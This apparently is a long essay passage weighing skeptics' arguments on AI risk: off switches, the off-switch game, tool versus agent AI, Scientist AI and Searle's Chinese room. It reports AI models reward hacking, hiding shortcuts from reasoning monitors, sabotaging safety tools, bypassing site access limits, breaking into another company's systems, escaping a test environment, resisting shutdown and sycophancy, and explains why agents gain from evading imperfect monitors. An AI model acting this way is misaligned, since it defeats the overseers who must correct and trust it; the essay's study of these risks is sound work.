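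The newest models from some companies cheat much less than others, as Gray Swan's comparison in the previous section showed. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered these results under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The improvement is real, but the lowest rate Gray Swan found was still 0.8%. If that rate carried over to a company's work, an agent given a thousand tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them.

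This behavior doesn't require a hidden plan. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training can produce this willingness. Suppose an agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule raises the agent's average reward if the extra reward is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. For example, if a violation brings 10 extra points, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the agent gains 10 points per violation and loses an average of 5. Training then favors treating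 the rule as an obstacle. More training can make this worse, because the agent may get better at evading the monitor.

Penalties can also teach a model the wrong lesson. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. Cheating can also spread beyond the task on which a model learned it, since reward hacking can lead to the emergent misalignment discussed in the previous section. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that an experimental Anthropic model trained on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety tools.

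Some unintended behavior has reached the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
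- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

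### Who is responsible?

Samuel was right that people are the source of these failures. OpenAI's researchers chose to train the boat on the game's score. Anthropic gave its models access to live websites during tests and was able to take that access away. Baum blames a training process that focuses on reward, and argues that under a safe method, more training would make a system safer.

If machines have no purposes except those that come from their makers' choices, as the skeptics said, then developers are responsible for what their systems do, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. A company can't excuse itself by saying that the model decided to submit the form.

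But a carmaker can be responsible for brakes that it expected to work. Makers can be responsible for a failure that no one intended or foresaw, so their responsibility doesn't show that they are in control. To be in control, they also have to notice the failure in time to do something about it. Wiener thought people were most likely to fail at this. He wrote that when a machine works faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

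## Could people simply switch a dangerous machine off?

Wiener worried that people would turn a machine off too late, but many skeptics thought that being able to turn it off was enough. If an AI began to do something dangerous, they argued, people would cut its power, whatever its goals were. In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers.

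In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that people should feel greatly humbled even so. In 2014 the engineer Alan Winfield wrote that there may well be a problem if people build human-level AI, if it fully understands how it works, if it improves itself into a superintelligence, if it starts to consume resources, and "if we fail to pull the plug". He judged the risk improbable, though not impossible. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a Scientific American column by Michael Shermer, later quoted his list of conditions with approval.

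The chain of five conditions is less reassuring than it seems, because the conditions aren't independent. If they were, and each had an even chance, all five would hold only about 3% of the time. But a machine that had met the first four would be the hardest kind to switch off.

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, gave a fuller version when he answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Gizmodo reports that he suggested people would notice if computers turned against them and start turning them off. He described the alternative, a "mad race to the last computer" between people and an AI that kept moving to new machines, as a movie. By December 2024 he was less relaxed. Fortune (2024) reports that he told an interviewer people should "seriously think about unplugging" a system once it can improve itself, and need to make sure the AI can't counteract the attempt.

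The reply depends on four assumptions:

- People notice the danger in time.
- There is one switch, or few enough that people can reach them all.
- The machine does not stop people from using it.
- The people in charge are willing to pay what switching off costs.

### Why would a machine resist?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, said there was no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts unless people built them in, which would support the third assumption.

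The main answer to this objection is Omohundro's argument that AI systems with many different goals would tend to develop the same basic drives, including self-preservation, which is an example of instrumental convergence. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it didn't fear death, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off.

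Russell concludes that people could no more switch off a superintelligent machine than beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo, which could beat the best human players, could not stop anyone from unplugging it. A machine's reason to stay on is dangerous only if the machine also knows about the switch and has some way to protect it. Russell's argument is about superintelligence and leaves open how capable a machine would have to be before people could no longer switch it off.

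Some language models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. One explanation is that unclear instructions cause much of this behavior. Even if that is right, people often give unclear instructions outside laboratories, so models could behave the same way there.

### The off-switch game

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what a designer needs from a machine with an off switch: people can safely turn it off, it tries neither to block the switch nor to trigger it, and it does its job well the rest of the time. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI looked for a way to add this behavior to a machine with a fixed goal. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

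In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for something better than indifference. Their robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a planned action immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. If the person always judges correctly, the choices have these average values:

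| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot does best to wait because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Leaving its switch alone serves the robot's only goal, the person's welfare, because the person has information the robot lacks.

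Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, so the value of waiting is

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5. If the person errs four times in ten (*e* = 0.4), waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer. At higher error rates, the robot does better by bypassing the person.

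The 0.4 comes from the robot's own chance of error, since it would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its best guess. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure of its action therefore has reason to bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

People sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. This becomes a problem when the machine is very sure of what people want but mistaken. Designers can't solve it by making the machine as unsure as possible, because that makes the machine less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

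### What the game assumes

The largest assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the person. The argument for concern is about machines that want something else, which would gain nothing from learning that a person disapproves. The game therefore offers no protection against a machine with the wrong goal, though it does show how a well-designed machine could stay correctable while it was still unsure what people wanted.

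The robot also has to treat the person's decision as evidence. If it regarded use of the switch as random, waiting would never beat the better of its other two choices. In the game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn the person's wishes from that source, and then decide what to do.

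Later work found more ways that deference can fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person sees the whole situation, and proves that the AI may then have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. A person with only some of the facts can make a sensible decision that the AI knows to be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a machine designed to defer can still resist correction if it has mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality.

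Companies have not built today's language models on this plan. They train models to follow instructions and accept correction, without giving them an explicit measure of how unsure they should be about what people want. *The Veto Variable* also describes a more hopeful idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that deference might become stable if training rewards it and penalizes avoiding shutdown. Whether this works depends on how far the training carries over to new situations, and the evidence on that is mixed.

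### Noticing in time

An off switch doesn't help if the damage is done before anyone can use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines causing harm before a human supervisor could react. They expected people to have fewer chances to intervene as machines became more autonomous.

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

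Both companies also changed how they detect trouble. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. By adopting these sensible measures, the companies concede Wiener's point. Schmidt had imagined that people would notice trouble and turn the computers off. Now a program does much of the detection and can stop the model before a person does, so safety depends on whether that program correctly identifies dangerous behavior.

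Neither incident required a model that wanted to survive. Anthropic said Mythos 5 still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to finish its task. Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, described the OpenAI agents as seeking a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme. Stopping models like these is much easier than stopping a machine that defends itself, but someone still has to notice the problem in time.

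### The withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest real use of an off switch came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee.

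According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Its other models stayed available. It said Fable had reached "hundreds of millions of people".

In late June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It then lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

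A developer can therefore use a single switch to quickly shut off a model that runs on computers it controls. The government's process was also short. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

But this was an easy test of whether people can switch a model off. The government was worried that people might get around Fable's safeguards, not about anything the model was doing by itself. The models had no part in the dispute, and customers could move to other models. If every leading model had the same dangerous fault, customers would have nothing comparable to move to.

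The people who could switch Fable off also disagreed about whether to do it. According to Bove, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. If the company was right, the officials made the kind of error that *e* stands for in the off-switch game. If the officials were right, the company resisted withdrawing a product it should have withdrawn.

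### Copies without a switch

The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the models for download. Anyone with a model's file and suitable hardware can run it without contacting the developer. The developer can take the file off its website, but existing copies keep working and nobody has a full list of them. A government can forbid their use, but it has to find the users to enforce the ban.

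Schmidt's race to the last computer seemed absurd because he pictured an AI fleeing from one machine to the next. But people now copy models for ordinary reasons, such as cost and privacy, before anyone has decided that a model is dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy had pointed out that even an AGI that was expensive to develop could spread quickly, because it would be cheap to copy. Hardware limits this somewhat, since the largest models need many specialized chips and large data centers are hard to hide, but smaller models need far less hardware.

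Someone who steals a model's files can also run a copy that its developer can't switch off. This is partly why AI companies guard those files closely.

Withdrawing one company's model also leaves its rivals' models available. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download. If so, switching off the best American model would keep its abilities out of public reach for about a year at most.

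### The cost of pressing it

The fourth assumption, about people, gets weaker as a technology becomes useful. Anthropic's website advertised two partnerships beneath its statement on the withdrawal. Tata Consultancy Services would provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and DXC Technology would integrate it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank can manage for 19 days without a model if it still has staff who know how to do the work. Once those people have left, the same order would stop the work.

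Suppose that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and that switching it off would do 1. Switching it off is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the danger is real. If people come to depend on the model, so that switching it off would do 20 units of harm, the chance has to be more than 20%. Early warnings are usually uncertain, so people who depend heavily on a system have good reason to wait for better evidence. By the time they have it, the damage may have begun, even if the machine does nothing to protect itself.

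Competition also makes it harder to switch a machine off. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless each stopped some work voluntarily, in both cases after something went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work in August 2026, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause.

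On November 30, Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's files, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

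Forecasters at the AI Futures Project instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their model suggested a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run while its research continued. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. If Anthropic observed this wait throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

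The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause, and its estimate measures only lost time. Six weeks of better security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Still, a company chose to stop before anything had gone wrong, and it stopped one part of its work for a limited time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

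### How much of the reply survives?

The skeptics were right about most of the systems that companies run on their own computers today. A company can switch off a model it hosts in an afternoon, and no model has shown that it could prevent this. This is a real safeguard, and it supports the later argument that people will have many chances to intervene.

Downloadable models have no single off switch. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but this safeguard will probably weaken as models work faster, with less supervision, and become better able to protect themselves. Even if a machine doesn't resist, people may depend on it too much to turn it off because of an uncertain warning.

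## Would AI remain a tool rather than become an agent?

Some skeptics thought people would hardly need an off switch, because an advanced AI could work out answers and leave people to act on them. A system like that is a tool AI, whereas an agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. If AI stayed a tool, step 4 of the argument for concern would fail, since a program without goals has no reason to preserve itself or gather resources.

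The most careful early statement of this view came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was considering whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. An early post on GiveWell's blog acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and called it a shame that many people laughed at the topic. But in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute had neglected tool AI, which he considered safer than the kind it hoped to build. Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, read a draft and admitted that the Institute had not written a clear answer to this point.

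### Calculating and acting

Karnofsky's example of a tool, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but nothing in the program depends on which road he takes, so deceiving him would serve no purpose.

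He described tools and agents as two procedures that differ only in their second step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using the available data | Make the same calculation |
| Step 2 | Report that action to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options | Carry out that action |

When a program calculates the best action in a separate step, programmers can choose whether it then takes that action or only reports it to the user. Karnofsky thought most or all modern software had this separate step. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

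From this he inferred that:

- A tool-AGI is possible, and should be the default picture of how AGI will work.
- People could see its reasoning and its predictions.
- It might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.
- It could help people work out how to make an agent safe, perhaps so well that all earlier work on the problem would stop mattering.

Karnofsky distinguished his proposal from an "oracle", which writers at the Institute usually pictured as an agent locked in a box, because a tool would not try to get out. He also answered two objections he had heard. If an AI had to improve itself to become powerful, people could let it do so for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. However, he was not highly confident that every intelligent system would keep calculating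 separate from acting.

Karnofsky didn't think a tool-AGI would be harmless. In emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took AI risk seriously, he had agreed that it would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program itself. So even if he was right about tools, AI could still pose a major risk.

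### Is a report harmless?

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that much of the difficulty is hidden in the step where the AI reports its plan to people. Anyone can roughly check a route by looking at a map, but Deep Blue could justify a chess move only with a search tree of billions of possible sequences. A more advanced planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

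A designer could ask for explanations that people understand. But the program would then have to choose among possible explanations, and it would need some measure of which is best. Yudkowsky thought the obvious measures would go wrong:

- **Accurate beliefs.** The program could score well with a prophecy that fulfills itself. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost.
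- **Good outcomes.** A false report would score well if believing it led the user to do whatever the program rated as good.
- **A happy user.** The program would favor reports that persuaded the user to take drugs.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could build a powerful planner by running the human method of prediction on faster hardware, as Karnofsky had suggested to Tallinn. Computer scientists took about 30 years to find a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that could beat that result would have to do original research and write its own programs, which requires much more than scoring a list of routes.

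In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a reporting procedure fixed in advance, with no score to maximize. He applied it to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes predictions by combining a huge number of programs, and that its users would have no idea what anything inside those programs represented. He also doubted that an AI could explain a plan alien to humans without considering which statements people would understand or misunderstand.

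Chatbots have since settled part of this dispute. Developers trained them partly on people's ratings of answers, rather than writing a fixed reporting procedure. This training rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. One result is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns that sycophancy can harm vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. Sycophancy is much milder than Yudkowsky's examples, but it has the same cause, and it happens in systems that only produce text.

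### Why would anyone build an agent?

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally makes suggestions and waits for a person to act on them. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that needs their input and overlook the rest. Programmers usually leave the user out when human advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

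Tallinn had raised a related problem in 2011. Someone could attach a trivial "master" program to a powerful tool, which would repeatedly query the tool for the next action and carry it out. In his example, the query is which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that such a program would probably be easy to write but thought few people would want one. He described hooking up a car so that Google Maps could drive it as "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were by then generally more interested in self-driving cars than in maps.

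Others had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to beat their rivals to power. He answered that anyone who released an AGI as an agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and would not slow down to apply the Institute's theories either. He concluded that the sensible precaution was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and that the Institute's research would not help.

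The writer Gwern Branwen later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that ordinary demand would be enough to turn tools into agents. People who ask for directions would rather be driven to their destination. Requiring a person to approve every action also slows the system down. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of machine work and ten minutes of human checking. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 11 minutes with the check, but only one minute without it. So the more the AI improves, the more a company gains by removing the person.

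The person may also stop being a useful check. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen expected agents to be more intelligent as well. A system that can choose what to look at, try things and learn from the results gets more useful data than one that learns from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves in human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional, and became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also match a tool by not acting when acting wouldn't help, at least if it has enough experience to learn when that is.

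The economic half of this argument has held up better. Language models gained a wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning to make the models better at hard tasks, as Branwen would have predicted. Branwen allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thought there would always be pressure to adopt them.

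*Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that even a cautious user might end up with an agent. The best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource well, and the AI is one of the user's most powerful resources. A tool working exactly as Karnofsky described could therefore recommend that its user turn it into an agent.

### How a chatbot becomes an agent

The chatbots of 2022 to 2024 largely fitted Karnofsky's description. A person typed a question, the model produced text, and the person decided what to do with it. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom", but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

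A developer turns a model that only produces text into an agent by adding access to software, a loop and a memory. A user could then ask it to buy a train ticket to Boston on Friday for under $80.

1. The developer writes an ordinary program that runs the model. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of commands, such as one for searching timetables and one for buying tickets.
2. The model produces the text that its training makes likely in this situation, which is a command to search Friday's timetable.
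3. The program recognizes the command and runs the search. This is the access to software, and it means that the model's text now has effects outside the conversation.
4. The program adds the search results to the text and runs the model again. This is the loop. The first train costs $95, so the model's next output is a command to look for an earlier one.
5. The program saves notes, such as the price limit and the trains already ruled out, and puts them back into the text when they are needed. This is the memory. It allows a task to continue for hours or days, even when the full record is too long for the model to process at once.
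6. The model finds a train for $72 and outputs a command to buy the ticket. The program buys it and runs the model once more, and the model outputs a message that the task is finished, which ends the loop.

Each time, the model produces text, just as it would in a chatbot. The surrounding program is Tallinn's "master" program, and a simple one can be very short. Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separated here, since deleting the part that runs the commands leaves a tool. But that separation also makes it easy to turn any good tool into an agent.

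Developers now also train models for this work by letting them attempt tasks in a loop and rewarding success. Such a model still can't act without access to commands, but its training has already shaped it to pursue tasks. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The case shows that an agent can find actions its developers didn't expect. It is weaker evidence that tools are unsafe, because o1 needed the ability to run commands, which the test gave it, to break out.

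### Agents in ordinary use

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes building more powerful agents as "a core focus of AI developers". *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives user demand as a commercial reason for this. An agent connected to someone's accounts can browse the web, send email and make purchases, so it can finish a task that a chatbot could only advise on.

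By December 2026, all four companies in Gray Swan's table had models that could work as agents. AI companies also give a growing share of their own research to agents. Developers now routinely connect tools to the controls, and their customers want them to, though Karnofsky had thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do so.

### How Karnofsky's inferences turned out

Karnofsky's guess that a general-purpose tool was possible was better than many of his critics thought. Chatbots could discuss almost any subject long before they could complete extended tasks on their own. However, tool mode was an accurate forecast of AI's direction for only a few years. Companies still offer chatbots, but the leading developers now train the underlying models to act as agents.

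Karnofsky imagined a program with a list of options and a score for each, but a neural network contains no such list that people can read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is useful, but this reasoning can omit what the model is really doing, as in the Google training run described earlier. Yudkowsky's doubts about AIXI apply fairly well to neural networks, because people can read the output without understanding the calculation that produced it.

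The claim that a tool has no reason to deceive is true of Google Maps, which scores a route the same way whatever the driver thinks of it. It isn't true in general of a model whose training rewards answers that people like or results that pass a test. Such a model can learn to mislead people if misleading them raises its score, whether or not it can act. The important difference is how developers train the system, which Karnofsky's two procedures leave out.

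**Help with safety.** Karnofsky was partly right. Automated monitors, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, now help people catch bad behavior by AI models. But in 2011 Karnofsky expected that a team with a powerful tool could very quickly rediscover everything the Singularity Institute had worked out and go far beyond it. AI has helped safety researchers without making their earlier work irrelevant. Much of this help comes from agents, so it doesn't clearly support the case for tools.

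Karnofsky assumed that people reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent would have no use for safety research. Today's agents are not yet the all-powerful systems he had in mind, but the companies building them do race one another, and they also spend heavily on training their models to behave. They have commercial reasons to, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Research on safe agents therefore found users among the companies that were racing. Karnofsky's call for security measures was still sound, because a company that cares about safety can release something too early.

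### Are tools still safer?

The forecast that AI would remain a tool was wrong, but the spread of agents doesn't refute the separate design claim that tools are safer. The break-in at Hugging Face described in the previous section gives that claim some support, because a model can't enter another company's computers unless some program carries out its commands. Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk, but other researchers have taken up the idea of a powerful AI that doesn't act.

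The most developed proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI must have intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world to be dangerous in the way the group fears. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to answer questions with probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as an architectural bet, since the safety is supposed to come from the kind of system it is.

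Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The inference machine would average over all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. If there were two equally good theories, and an action had a 90% chance of causing harm under one and a 2% chance under the other, a network trained in the usual way might settle on either theory and give a confident answer. Scientist AI should report a 46% chance of harm.

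People could use Scientist AI to help with scientific research, or as a guardrail on agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if the chance was too high.

The 2026 version of the plan addresses Yudkowsky's worry about reports. Bengio and colleagues would convert most training text from "X" into "this person wrote X" and have the system estimate separately whether X is true. The system would then learn to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate them. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people see it, so a self-fulfilling prediction would get no extra reward.

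Even with this kind of training, a dangerous system could turn up by accident. The paper proves that, under its assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training favors those errors. They also specify what converting the training text has to achieve, but they don't supply a finished method for doing it.

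The main objection is the one Tallinn made in 2011. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers, and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues accept this and suggest using another copy of Scientist AI to withhold dangerous answers, but they say laws and treaties would also be necessary. Their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. If the approach works, it will prevent a system from developing its own goals, but people could still give it goals.

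Branwen's economic argument is also a problem for the plan, because a company that sold only answers would compete with companies that sell finished work. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favors more autonomous AI, and they see global coordination as the only solution. Companies would accept the guardrail more easily, since they could keep selling agents and add a check that works much faster than a person. But Bengio and colleagues also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Someone would have to build a Scientist AI that keeps up with the best agents, using methods that, as of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried only on small theories in particular fields.

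## Must a machine be conscious to be dangerous?

Supporters of tool AI want to build machines without goals. The philosopher John Searle thought that computers already had none. He argued that a computer has no mind, so it can't want to harm anyone. Samuel had also denied that machines have a will, but Searle supported his view with a famous thought experiment.

### The Chinese room

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle published the argument in 1980 in response to researchers who claimed that their programs understood English sentences. He retold it for a wider audience in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, 1990).

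Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the ones the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. When someone asks for his favorite color, he answers "blue" without knowing that anyone has mentioned a color.

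A computer running a program does what Searle does in the room, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by following the rules, neither does the computer. He set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Programs handle symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about something, a property that philosophers call intentionality.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
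4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

One common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man, who is only part of it, does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. He also extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people, none of whom knows Chinese, each doing the work of one part of a network. The dispute continues, and Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* holds that large language models fatally undermine the argument.

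Searle's Chinese room argument is narrower than people often suppose. He claimed only that running a program isn't enough by itself for thinking. He wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that a computer can't think, and he called it "up for grabs" whether only biological systems could. Even if he was right, the argument doesn't limit what a computer can do, since it assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

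### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014, Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes passages in which he wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the prospect of their killing everyone was "not a real danger". He allowed that behavior is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he argued that anyone worried about a malicious superintelligence has to show that its malice could be real, which would require consciousness.

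His argument can be written as five steps:

1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Without consciousness, nothing has real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A machine can set out on its own to destroy humanity only if it has a real motive.
4. So no computer will set out on its own to destroy humanity.
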